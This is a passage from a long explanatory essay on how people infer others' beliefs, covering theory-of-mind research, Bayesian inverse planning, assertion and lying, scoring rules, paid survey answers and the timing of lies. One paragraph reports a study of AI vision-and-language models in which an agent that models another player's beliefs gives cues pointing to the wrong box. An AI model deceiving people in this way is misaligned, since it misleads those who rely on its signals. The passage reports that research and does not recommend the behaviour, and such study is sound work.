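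For beliefs, the fast system would track simple relations between an agent, an object and a place, such as where Sally last came across her marble. Apperly and Butterfill call these belief-like states. In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) compare tracking them to avoiding poisonous food by its smell. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can still stay safe much of the time, because poisonous food often smells bad. Similarly, an infant might anticipate many actions based on false beliefs without having the concept of a belief. The slow system can deal with any belief the observer could hold herself, but it needs attention and working memory.

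Several experiments support the claim that tracking beliefs takes effort. In one by Elisa Back and Apperly, which Butterfill and Apperly cite, adults took longer to answer an unexpected question about what someone else believed than a matched question about the facts. If they had been tracking the belief all along, the answer should have been ready. Other experiments found that just keeping someone's belief in mind slows people down, even when the experimenter has told them what it is. Yet adults also seem to track some beliefs without trying. When Ágnes Kovács and colleagues asked adults to locate a ball, the adults were slower if an onlooker had a false belief about where it was, even though the onlooker was irrelevant to the task.

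The proposal predicts that the fast system will fail in particular ways. Low and colleagues describe a test with a robot that is blue on one side and red on the other. An onlooker sees what looks like a blue robot enter box B and a red one leave it for box A, but it is the same robot, which turned round inside B. The onlooker should expect to find a blue robot still in B, and most adults say so when asked. But the adults' own eyes go to box A, where the robot really is, as if the adults were tracking the object and ignoring how it looked to the onlooker. When the task is only about where an object is, their eyes go to the right place.

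Some psychologists think instead that there is one system, present from infancy, and that three-year-olds fail the spoken task because they have to choose an answer and suppress their own knowledge. Low and colleagues object that children's self-control varies across cultures, but their performance on false-belief tasks doesn't vary correspondingly. Defenders of the single system reply to Back and Apperly that adults may have inferred the belief automatically and then needed time to retrieve it from memory. Some of the support for the two-systems proposal also comes from eye-movement experiments of a kind that has often failed to replicate.

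If the proposal is right, nobody can use the fast system to tell whether Ruth believes that officials rigged the election, because that belief is not about where an object is. The members have to work it out, which takes attention, and they may not bother during a long meeting.

### Inverse planning

To plan, an agent starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. An observer who assumes that the agent plans roughly rationally can go the other way, from the action back to the beliefs and desires. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this idea into a model of how people understand actions. The observer uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence:

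P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire).

The left side is the probability that the agent has a certain belief and desire, given what she did. The right side is the probability that someone with that belief and desire would act as she did, multiplied by the probabilities the observer gave to the belief and to the desire beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates this product for every combination of belief and desire, then rescales the results to add up to one.

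In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) illustrate the inference with a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but it has only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this usually conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck was round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears.

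A small calculation gives the same result. The student turned back from the Lebanese truck, so we can ignore the possibility that he liked it best. That leaves four hypotheses, which we treat as equally likely at the start. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability that a student who fits it would walk past the Korean truck. The numbers are invented.

| He wants | He expects the Mexican truck | Prior | Likelihood of walking on | Probability afterwards |
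|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican | yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Mexican | no, he doubts it | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Korean | yes | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Korean | no, he doubts it | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The probability that he wants Mexican food is 0.69 + 0.23, or about 0.92. The probability that he expected the Mexican truck is 0.69 + 0.04, or 0.73. The belief is harder to infer because a student who loves Mexican food may look round the corner even if he doubts the truck is there, since looking takes only a few steps.

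If looking took more effort, we could infer more about his belief from his action. Suppose the far spot is a long walk away, so the likelihood for the doubter falls from 0.3 to 0.05 and the other likelihoods stay the same. The probability that he expected the truck then rises to 0.90.

The answer also depends on what the observer thought beforehand. If he knows that students rarely expect the Mexican truck, he might give that belief a prior of 0.2 instead of 0.5. With the original likelihoods, the probability that the student wants Mexican food hardly changes, at 0.89, but the probability that the student expected to find the truck drops to 0.40. Bayes' rule makes the observer put numbers on his assumptions, but one action still fits many beliefs.

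In *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) ask where such assumptions come from. They point out that even the Maxi story has one right answer only because we fill in the gaps. For example, Maxi might know that his mother always puts chocolate in the other cupboard. We ignore this possibility because of how people tell stories, but we can't rely on that in real life. They argue that we learn from dealing with other people which beliefs to consider and which to find plausible. On their account, good mindreading partly means attributing the beliefs that others around us would also attribute.

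This explains why observers can be confident and agree with one another on little evidence. It also suggests why a whole branch could be wrong about Ruth. The members learned from each other that people who wear the badge believe p, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Apperly and colleagues would accept that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but they deny that accuracy alone can be the standard, because we never have enough evidence to determine what someone thinks. Still, a member who needs to know whether Ruth will support the branch in a crisis will care more about being right than about agreeing with the others.

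Multiplying P(belief) by P(desire) also assumes that the two are independent, meaning that what people want doesn't influence what they believe. This is reasonable enough for a student and a food truck. But if Ruth talks herself into p because she wants standing, her desire makes the belief more likely. The general version of the model allows for this by giving a prior to each combination of belief and desire, but the observer then has to know how prone people are to wishful thinking.

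### How well the model matches people

The full model of Baker and colleagues also computes what the student can see from each point on his path, updates his beliefs when he sees something new, applies a small penalty for every step, and allows for some random error in his choices.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations in which a triangle, standing for the student, moved around a simple map. The layout, the trucks and the path varied, giving 73 scenarios for analysis. After each animation, participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had thought was in the far spot when he set out.

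The second experiment reversed the task. Its 176 participants knew which of three food carts an agent liked best, but couldn't see where the carts were and had to infer their locations from the agent's route. The agent's two preferred carts might also be closed. If the agent saw what was in the north spot, went to look in the west and then came back to the north, most people inferred that the favourite cart was in the west but closed and that the second choice was in the north, matching the model's inference.

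Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumed that the agent already knew where everything was, which is roughly the teleological stance. Another assumed that walking took no effort. The last used only the direction of movement, so it relied on regularities like those the least skilled observer knows. The table gives the correlation between each model's output and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

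| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model matched people's judgements of what the student wanted better than their judgements of what he believed. Judgements of desire depended mainly on the general shape of his route, while judgements of belief also shifted with small changes in the layout. We should expect this if the evidence for a belief depends on how far someone had to walk to act on it, as it does in the calculation.

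The result for beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because the model that used only the direction of movement did about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that the simpler model's predictions fell into two clumps and missed the finer differences in people's answers. They also had to fit it separately to each experiment, and it did much worse on the hidden carts. This is a fair defence of the full model as a whole, but it leaves open whether people needed to reason about minds to answer the belief questions in the first experiment.

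The correlations show only that people draw roughly the conclusions that Bayes' rule would give if agents were roughly rational. They don't show how accurate those conclusions are, because the student was a triangle and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues suggest that this reasoning may be accurate for people walking to get food, since people probably plan such things well. They warn that observers may assume the same rationality in situations where people lack it.

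### From actions to sentences about belief

People also describe beliefs in words rather than probabilities, saying that Ruth *thinks* it will rain, that it *might*, or that she is *sure*. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended inverse planning to such sentences. Its model infers from a person's actions how probable she takes various things to be, then compares those probabilities with a threshold for each word. The thresholds that best fitted people's judgements were 0.75 for "believes", 0.20 for "might" and 0.95 for "must". So if Ruth takes an umbrella, and the model infers that she gives rain a probability of 0.4, then "Ruth believes it might rain" is true and "Ruth believes it will rain" is false.

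Ying and colleagues tested this with animations of a player who searches boxes for keys, unlocks doors and tries to reach a gem. One group of people wrote sentences about what the player believed, and about 200 others rated some of these sentences, along with others that did not fit. In one animation, the player first walks away from box 3. At that point, the raters thought it fairly likely that the player believed box 3 was empty, and the model's estimate was also fairly high. After the player opened box 2, found nothing and headed back towards box 3, ratings for "The player believes that box 3 is empty" fell. Those for "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" fell less sharply. The player might have been sure at first that box 3 was empty, or might only have thought box 2 was a better choice.

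Across all the sentences, the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.76. The correlation fell to 0.10 when Ying and colleagues assumed that the player already knew where the keys were, and to 0.40 when they assumed that the player just moved towards the gem and could not plan to fetch a key first. They had adjusted the thresholds to fit the same ratings, which favors the full model somewhat, but this is unlikely to explain such large differences.

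Watching also takes time, and an observer has to decide when to stop. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) models someone who wants to find out which of several wizards holds an amulet and can learn by watching another agent visit them. The observer considers every combination of goal and belief the other agent might have, and estimates how much longer it would take to learn the answer by watching. Members of Ruth's branch face a similar choice, and may settle for a first impression because following her around would take more time than the answer is worth to them.

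### An agent who knows she is watched

The student in the food-truck model cares about food and the number of steps he takes, and he has no beliefs about the observer. Baker and colleagues leave beliefs about other people's beliefs to future work. They give the example of Harold, who thinks the morning star is less beautiful than Julie wants him to think she is, and say it is an open question whether models like theirs can handle such thoughts.

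Now suppose Ruth is looking for lunch. She wants Korean food and has heard that the Mexican truck is away today, but the branch chair, whose cousin runs the Mexican truck, is watching from a window. She walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, then turns back and eats Korean food. If the chair uses the same four hypotheses and likelihoods as before, he gives a probability of 0.92 that she wanted Mexican food and 0.73 that she expected to find it. He is wrong on both points, although he applied Bayes' rule correctly.

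More evidence of the same kind would make this worse. If Ruth repeats the walk the next day and the chair treats it as new evidence about the same belief and desire, his probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.90.

The chair could do better by adding a fifth hypothesis, that Ruth wants Korean food, doubts that the Mexican truck is there, and wants him to think she prefers it. Such a person would very probably take the walk, so let the likelihood be 0.9. If the chair starts by treating all five hypotheses as equally likely, then after one walk he now assigns a probability of 0.55 to her wanting Mexican food and 0.43 to her having expected to find the truck. The second probability falls below one half because someone putting on this act would want the truck to be absent, so that she wouldn't risk having to eat there.

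This caution also makes the chair less sure about sincere people. When someone who really loves Mexican food takes the same walk, he now gives that desire a probability of only 0.55 too. If he thinks that such performances are rare, and makes the fifth hypothesis a tenth as likely as each of the others, the probability is 0.86. He is then usually right about other people but still badly wrong about Ruth. A pretender therefore does best where observers have little reason to expect pretence.

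Ruth has to do some mindreading too, because she must predict what the chair will conclude from her walk. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes the same requirement for a robot that tries to make its goal obvious to an onlooker. The onlooker only has to think about the robot's goal, but the robot has to estimate what the onlooker thinks its goal is. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), which tests AI models that process images and text, applies this to deception. In its competitive condition, an agent that acts only on its own preferences reveals where the reward is by going straight to that box. An agent that represents what the other player believes can give cues that point to the wrong box. The paper treats deception as impossible without representing beliefs in this way. Krstić's firefly, which deceives without representing what anyone believes, is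 a counterexample if we accept his functional account. But Ruth has invented her performance for one man and his cousin's truck, while the firefly repeats a single trick.

The chair can also ask what Ruth expects him to conclude, and she can take that into account too. Baker and colleagues mention models in which agents represent each other in this way at many levels, but their own observer uses only the first level. If Apperly and Butterfill are right, each extra level also needs the slow and effortful system.

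An observer may learn more by changing the situation than by thinking harder about the same walk. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats this as a design problem in which an investigator chooses the setting where an agent's actions will reveal most about its mind. The chair could ask his cousin to park round the corner on a day when Ruth thinks he is away. If she sees the Mexican truck and goes back for Korean food, the chair has good evidence that she was pretending to love Mexican food. If she buys a taco, she may love Mexican food, or she may want his good opinion enough to eat one anyway.

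## Inferring beliefs from what an agent says

The chair could ask Ruth which food she likes instead of moving his cousin's truck. Asking is even more useful for a belief like p, because few everyday actions depend on whether officials rigged an election. But saying p takes Ruth almost no effort, and she knows who is listening, so she might say it without believing it.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining", even though the sentence could easily be true. For example, the speaker might be in a room without windows and believe it is dry while it rains outside. The sentence does not contradict itself, since "It is raining, but Ruth doesn't believe it" and "It was raining, but I didn't believe it" both sound normal.

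The usual explanation is that a person who asserts something presents herself as believing it. In the first half of the sentence the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining, and in the second half she denies believing it. Hearers expect speakers to believe what they assert, so strongly that they would probably take her to be expressing surprise. Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, think that a speaker presents herself as *knowing* what she asserts, since "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds almost as bad. People normally believe what they know, so on either view an observer can take an assertion as a sign of belief.

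When Ruth tells the branch that officials rigged the election, she presents herself as believing it, even if she never mentions her beliefs. She therefore can't sensibly add, "but I don't believe they did." Moore's paradox explains why hearers assume she believes what she asserts. How much they should trust her depends on how often people in her position assert things they don't believe.

### How strong the evidence is

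We can use Bayes' rule again. Suppose a member gives a probability of 0.5 to Ruth's believing p, and thinks that a believer would say p at a meeting with probability 0.9. Let n be the probability that a non-believer would say it. After hearing her say p, he should give her belief a probability of

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + n × 0.5) = 0.9 / (0.9 + n).

If she has the chance to say p and doesn't, we replace 0.9 with 0.1 and n with 1 − n.

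| Chance that a non-believer says p | Probability of belief if she says p | Probability of belief if she stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The top row fits a branch where nobody gains by saying p. In the middle row, the branch promotes people who say p, so six in ten non-believers say it. In the bottom row, non-believers say p as often as believers do, so a member who hears Ruth say it learns nothing about what she believes.

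In the middle row, saying p raises the probability that Ruth believes it only from 0.5 to 0.6, but keeping quiet lowers it to 0.2. Doubters may therefore say p mainly because silence would give them away, and the more of them do so, the less anyone can learn from hearing it.

The members may not notice how little they learn from Ruth's statement. If they start out 90 per cent sure that any given person in the branch believes p, they will be 93 per cent sure after Ruth says it, even when six in ten non-believers would say the same. Almost all of that confidence comes from what they assumed beforehand. Hearing her say p at ten meetings in a row doesn't help much either. Ten independent statements would raise the probability from 50 to 98 per cent, but a person who has decided to pretend will say p every time.

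Now suppose Ruth says publicly that she doubts p. Perhaps one doubter in twenty would dare to do this, and one believer in two hundred. The probability that she doubts p then rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Such statements are rare, but they are convincing because doubters are ten times as likely as believers to make them. United States federal courts use similar reasoning. They generally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said outside court, but they make an exception when the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to her own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it.

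Whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest depends on who hears it. Ruth risks nothing by admitting her doubts about p to a sister who finds it ridiculous, and she might even exaggerate them. She could also admit to the branch that one minor rumour about ballot boxes is false, so that she seems candid when she then says p.

### What makes lying possible

When every non-believer says p as readily as a believer, the words may seem to have changed their meaning, so that "officials rigged the election" now means something like "I am on your side". The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* develops this idea into a puzzle about whether anyone can lie at all.

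The essay uses sender-receiver games, in which a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver uses the signal to guess the state. If both gain when the guess is right, they tend to settle on a code. If the sender gains when the guess is wrong, she has a reason to stop using any signal that helps the receiver, so no code develops. In these models, the meaning of a signal is the change it makes to a well-informed receiver's probabilities. Suppose someone says "dog" and points at a dog four times out of five, and at a tree the fifth time. By this definition, "dog" means *probably a dog, possibly a tree*, and the speaker is always right, even though we would like to say that "dog" means *dog* and that the speaker sometimes lies.

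The essay applies this to a simplified version of the predatory firefly. A male approaches a spot that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first only mates flash, so after a flash he can be certain of a mate. When predators begin to copy the flash, he is still certain of a mate, and some predators eat the males that approach. Eventually the males adapt, and a flash correctly raises their probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. If deceiving someone means moving his beliefs away from the truth, a predator that flashes no longer deceives anyone, because its flash makes the male think a predator is more likely. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter J. Lewis accept this conclusion, although they agree that the flash seems deceptive.

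A comment under the essay shows what is wrong with this definition. A searcher wants something that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west. Two thirds of the witnesses she might ask want to help her, and the rest want to send her the wrong way. The object is in the north, but a hostile witness says it is in the south. The searcher knows some witnesses are hostile, so she gives the south a probability of 2/3 and the north 1/3. Her probability for the true answer has risen from 1/4, yet she walks south. The witness has deceived her by raising her probability for a false answer even more. Similarly, the male firefly approaches a flash because he now thinks a mate is likely.

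This explains how a signal can still mislead receivers who know that some senders lie, but not why we should say that the flash means a mate. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett propose that a signal's content comes from the situations in which sender and receiver have a common interest. A male and his mate both gain when he finds her, so the flash means that a mate is here, and the predator exploits that meaning. The same idea applies to Ruth. Her neighbours use "rigged" and "election" in countless conversations where nobody wants to mislead anyone, including arguments about the village raffle. The words get their meaning from those conversations and keep it when the branch uses them insincerely. An assertion can therefore be a false claim about an election even when it isn't evidence of what the speaker believes.

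Lying also works only if enough people tell the truth. In another comment's example, 49 per cent of people are good, 49 per cent are evil but truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. If you ask a stranger whether he is good and he says yes, the probability that he is good rightly rises from 0.49 to 0.96, so an evil liar gets the trust he wanted. A second commenter objected that evil people who think strategically would all lie. Everybody would then say yes, so the answer would be worthless and lying would bring no advantage. The reply was that some people are willing to do harm but not to lie. Similarly, Ruth can gain credit by saying p only while many doubters refuse to say it.

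### Recovering the truth from a false message

Montaigne wrote that we can't simply believe the opposite of what a liar says, because the opposite of the truth has a hundred thousand shapes. Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, argue that a hearer can still often narrow down the truth if she knows which way the speaker wants to mislead her and the speaker has more reason to avoid bigger lies. If a friend who is always late says he is five minutes away, he is probably farther away than that, since he wants to seem punctual, but he would hardly say five minutes if he were three hours away.

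Oey and Vul tested this with a game about marbles. In each round the sender drew 100 red and blue marbles on a screen, and could change the colour of some by clicking on them before the judge saw the display. The judge then guessed how many of the original marbles had been red. Judges lost a point for each marble their guess was off by, and senders gained a point for each marble of error in the direction they wanted. Senders wanted the guess to be too high for some participants and too low for others, and judges knew which direction the sender wanted.

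The effort needed to lie also varied. For some participants, each change of colour took one click. For others, the first change took one click, the second two and the third three, so changing four marbles took ten clicks. The 131 students in the analysis each played 100 rounds against a computer, alternating between the two roles, and nobody told them whether their opponent was human.

As senders, students who wanted a high guess added about six red marbles on average, and those who wanted a low guess removed about five. They changed about 7.4 marbles when each change took one click, but only about 2.5 when each change took more clicks than the last. As judges, they corrected in the right direction, guessing about seven below the reported number when the sender wanted a high guess and about six above it when the sender wanted a low one. They corrected by about four marbles more when each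 change took the sender only one click.

The computer's lies averaged five marbles whatever the cost of lying, and judges were not told after each round how close they had come. So the judges must have corrected more when lying cost less because they expected bigger lies. They seem to have worked this out from their own behaviour, since students who told bigger lies as senders also made bigger corrections as judges. The size of students' own lies explained 32 per cent of the variation in corrections that remained after Oey and Vul accounted for the sender's goal and the cost of lying. *Strategic behavior in social environments* (Oey, 2023) reports similar results from a larger version with 204 participants. On average, judges corrected by about as much as human senders lied.

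That is well calibrated to people in general, but an observer who assumes others are like her will misjudge anyone who isn't. A scrupulous member of Ruth's branch would correct too little when judging Ruth, while a habitual liar would correct too much when judging the sincere members.

One might expect an arms race, in which senders exaggerate more because judges correct, and judges then correct more. A small calculation shows why this need not happen. Suppose that a sender earns 10 points for each marble of error, and that a lie of L marbles costs her L² points. If the judge subtracts c marbles from whatever she reports, her total is

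10 × (L − c) − L²,

which is highest when L is 5, whatever the value of c. The judge who works this out subtracts 5 and gets the right answer. The sender gains nothing by lying, but she cannot afford to stop, because if she reported the truth the judge would still subtract 5.

Oey's simulations, which add some randomness to both players' choices, gave a similar result. Lies settled at a stable size, and the judges' estimates were right on average but less precise. The truth explained 61 per cent of the variation in their estimates, compared with 74 per cent when senders wanted to help, and the figure fell towards zero as the deterrents to lying weakened relative to its reward. Senders who wanted to help also had to exaggerate if judges expected many liars. The same happens in letters of recommendation, where an honest referee who calls a good candidate "good" may ruin her chances.

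Ruth's claim is harder to correct than a reported number of marbles. The members know which way she would mislead them, because nobody gains standing by seeming to doubt p. But p is either true or false, so the lie comes in only one size, and a doubter can assert p as easily as a believer can. The members can discount what she says, as in the middle row of the earlier table, but they can't recover her belief by subtracting an amount from her claim. If she also says how sure she is, or how many ballots officials faked, they have a quantity to correct, and the method may work if bigger claims would be harder for her to make.

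### Epistemic vigilance

Most people do something like this without calculating. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues use the title phrase for the mental mechanisms that protect people from misinformation. They argue that people gain too much from listening to each other to stop, but that speakers often do better if their hearers believe something false. If hearers had no defence, they would lose by listening, and communication would eventually collapse. Since it hasn't, they infer that people evolved ways of filtering what they hear.

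Hearers filter what they are told by its source and its content. They ask whether the speaker is competent and means well, and even young children prefer to learn from people who have been right before. They also compare the claim with what they already believe, and if the two conflict, they have to reject the claim, doubt its source or revise their own beliefs. Sperber and colleagues think people are vigilant without being generally suspicious, like pedestrians on a busy street who trust each other not to collide but watch for anyone who is careless or aggressive.

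Hearers do little better than chance when they try to spot liars from their manner, so they need to attend to content and motive. Even then, they can miss a careful speaker's deception. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues study speakers who mislead by choosing which truths to tell. A researcher paid by a drug company might correctly report that some patients improved and leave out that most did not. Nothing in the report is false, so a hearer has to ask why the researcher chose to mention these patients. Fang and colleagues model the hearer's inference as Bayesian reasoning about the speaker's choice.

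A speaker can also design a lie to pass the content filter. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) models a speaker who weighs what she would gain from a lie against the risk that the hearer will find it implausible, and a hearer who weighs the speaker's motive against how likely the claim is to be true. They tested the model with another marble game, in which the receiver could accuse the sender of lying. In one experiment, the receiver saw only some of the marbles in the jar, and these could suggest a different mixture from the real one. Senders told bigger lies when the visible marbles made a big number seem plausible. The marbles the receiver could see affected the size of the lies far more than the senders' own knowledge of the jar did.

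Ruth's pretence easily gets past both filters because the members already accept p and have little reason to question the competence or good will of someone who agrees with them. Vigilance mainly protects people from accepting false claims, but the members need to judge whether Ruth believes what she says.

### Bets and scoring rules

If talk is cheap, observers can try to make it expensive. Suppose a member offers Ruth an even bet on p for a stake of S dollars. As before, let b be the probability she gives to p and s the dollar value of the standing she gains, here by accepting the bet in front of everyone. If refusing brings her nothing, she accepts when

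S × (2b − 1) + s > 0.

If s is 15, she accepts a 10-dollar bet whatever she believes, just as she would give to the recount fund. She accepts a 100-dollar bet only if b is above 0.425. So a bet is good evidence of belief only if the stake is large compared with the social reward for taking it.

A bet also shows only which side of a threshold her belief lies on. An observer who wants the exact probability can use a proper scoring rule, which is a payment scheme designed so that a person who wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting the probability she really has. The best-known example comes from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. Ruth reports a probability q for p, and later receives

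K × (1 − (x − q)²) dollars,

where K is the largest possible payment, and x is 1 if p turns out to be true and 0 if not. Her expected payment is

K × [b × (1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − b) × (1 − q²)].

The expected payment changes with q at a rate of 2K × (b − q), so it is highest when q equals b. Suppose that K is 10 dollars and Ruth gives p a probability of 0.3. She expects 7.90 dollars if she reports 0.3 and 4.30 dollars if she reports 0.9. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between x and q, Ruth would do best to report 0, and anyone with a probability above one half would do best to report 1.

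Under Brier's rule, the expected penalty for misreporting is K × (q − b)², so bigger lies are penalized more, as they were for the senders with the rising number of clicks. This lets observers correct for a motive they know about. Suppose that Ruth's report is public and raises her standing by an amount worth s × q to her. Her best report is b + s/(2K), capped at 1. With s at 15 and K at 10, she reports 1 whenever b is at least 0.25. With K at 100 and b at 0.3, she reports 0.375, and a member who knows s can subtract 0.075 to recover her real probability.

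Both methods need somebody to settle whether p is true. If Ruth sincerely thinks that officials rigged the election and that the courts are covering it up, she should refuse a bet that a court will settle. Under a scoring rule, someone who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to one half than her own, since this makes the payment vary less. A scoring rule is also a set of gambles on p, so if money is worth more to Ruth when the election was stolen from her party, Baccelli's problem applies here too.

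### Paying for answers to political questions

In surveys, supporters of different parties regularly disagree about plain facts. American unemployment fell from 7.1 per cent to 5.5 per cent between 1980 and 1988, under a Republican president. In 1988, when asked whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980, over 80 per cent of strong Republicans said better, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. Either the Democrats believed something false or many of them were using their answers to criticise the president.

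Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tried to separate these explanations by paying people for correct answers. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Some respondents got one dollar (in 2004) or two dollars (in 2008) for each correct answer, while a control group got nothing for being right. They measured partisan bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that suited the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the opposite direction. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1.

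In 2008, another group received no extra money but read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was important. The table gives the 2008 results as percentages of answers, with the bias in points.

| | Control | Appeal for accuracy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in own party's favour | 38.3 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| Correct | 33.2 | 33.5 | 35.7 |
| Wrong in the other direction | 28.4 | 31.6 | 30.3 |
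| Partisan bias | 9.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The free appeal worked about as well as the money, although the estimates from a single survey are imprecise.

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found larger effects. In their two experiments, paying for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by more than half. They also paid some people a smaller amount for answering "don't know", and in that group the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. They added this second payment because someone who doesn't know the answer otherwise loses nothing by guessing in her party's favour. If a correct answer pays a dollar and "don't know" pays 33 cents, she can expect to earn more by admitting her ignorance when she thinks her best guess has less than a one in three chance of being right.

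Payment has had similar effects on judgements of political news. In one experiment, paying participants for accuracy raised the share of true articles they rated as accurate from 38 to 56 per cent when the articles did not suit their party. It did not clearly change their ratings of false articles, or of true ones that suited their party. In another group, with a social incentive as well as an accuracy incentive, the figure was 46 per cent, not reliably higher than without payment.

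Researchers disagree about what changes when people are paid to answer accurately. Prior and colleagues conclude that many partisans know, or could work out, facts that don't suit their party, but report them only when they have a reason to be accurate. Their best evidence is that incentives made no difference to people who knew little about politics, but reduced bias among those who knew more and so had more knowledge to withhold.

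But if people had been hiding correct answers, the appeal for accuracy should have raised the percentage of correct answers, and it hardly changed. Instead, some respondents seem to have replaced errors that suited their party with errors that didn't. Prior and colleagues suggest that people who don't know a figure often infer it from their party's view of the president, and that people who want to be accurate may distrust that inference and overcorrect. If so, payment changes how people arrive at an answer rather than revealing a belief they already had. Later survey research also attributes more of the gap to guessing by people who don't know the answer than to deliberate cheerleading by people who do.

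People who are paid may also report what they think the researchers will accept. A Democrat who thought that a Republican government had falsified the unemployment figures could still earn two dollars by giving the official figure. The appeal for accuracy could have prompted the same response, since it began by mentioning government statistics. This matters less for petrol prices than for a claim like p, where distrust of officials is part of the belief.

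The paid answer may not be the one that matters. In a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that these experiments show how weak incentives make people irrational about politics, and that elections resemble the unpaid condition. A single vote almost never changes the result, so a voter loses almost nothing by being wrong. Unpaid answers may therefore predict votes better than paid ones, whether or not they express ordinary beliefs. The members can probably predict Ruth's vote at the next branch meeting from what she says when no money is at stake, but to learn whether she would put her savings into a legal challenge to the election, they would do better to find out what she says when a wrong answer would cost her money.

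## The mental work of lying

Saying p may take Ruth some thought, even though it costs her no money. If lying is hard work, someone who has to profess p for years might find it easier to believe p. How much easier depends on what a liar has to do that a believer doesn't.

*Lying Takes Time* (Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, 2017) describes a theory by the psychologist Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues that divides a lie into four stages. The truth comes to mind, and the speaker then decides whether and how to alter it, constructs the lie, and delivers it. According to *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection* (Vrij, Mann and colleagues, 2007), liars are less likely than truthful people to assume that others will believe them, so they watch their own manner and the hearer's reactions more closely. A liar who will meet the same people again also has to remember what she said.

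| Task | Ruth, who doubts p | A sincere believer in p |
|---|---|---|
| Recall the truth | Her doubts come to mind | Her belief comes to mind, and she can say it |
| Hold it back | She stops herself voicing the doubts | Nothing to hold back |
| Decide to lie | She judges whether to lie and how far to go | She decides only whether to speak |
| Build an alternative | She works out what a believer would say | She says what she thinks |
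| Model the hearer | She keeps track of what each person knows about her | She thinks about how to explain or persuade |
| Watch her manner | She checks that she sounds convinced | She mostly takes this for granted |
| Remember the story | She keeps track of what she told whom | She can consult her belief again |

The last column applies to the believer even though p is false, because her words match what she thinks. If an outsider asks her about the court rulings, she still has to find a reply, as Ruth does, and she may worry about looking foolish.

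### Timing a lie

Most of the measurements are reaction times. In a common experiment, the Sheffield Lie Test, a volunteer answers simple yes-or-no questions by pressing keys on a computer, and the colour of each question signals whether she should lie. If she came by bus, she answers "Did you come by bus?" with "yes" when it appears in yellow and "no" when it appears in blue. She answers the same questions both ways, so a difference in speed can't be due to some questions being harder. The experimenters average her times for at least 20 lies and 20 truths and subtract one average from the other.

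In the Concealed Information Test, a volunteer has to hide that she recognises something, such as her own first name, when it appears among other names. She presses "no" for every name except a target name she has just learned, so she lies only when she sees her own.

Suchotzki and colleagues combined 114 reaction-time experiments on lying, with 3,307 participants. In the 90 with average times available, lies took 115 milliseconds longer than truths. The gap was 180 milliseconds in the Sheffield Lie Test and 49 in the Concealed Information Test.

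Their measure of effect size, d, is the average gap divided by the gap's standard deviation, which measures how much the gap varies between people. They found a d of 1.26, or 1.05 after correcting for studies that probably went unpublished because their results were weak. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a d of 1.05 means that about 85 per cent of people are slower when they lie. This is a large effect by the usual standards because the delay is so consistent between people. A delay of five milliseconds would have the same d if it varied little enough.

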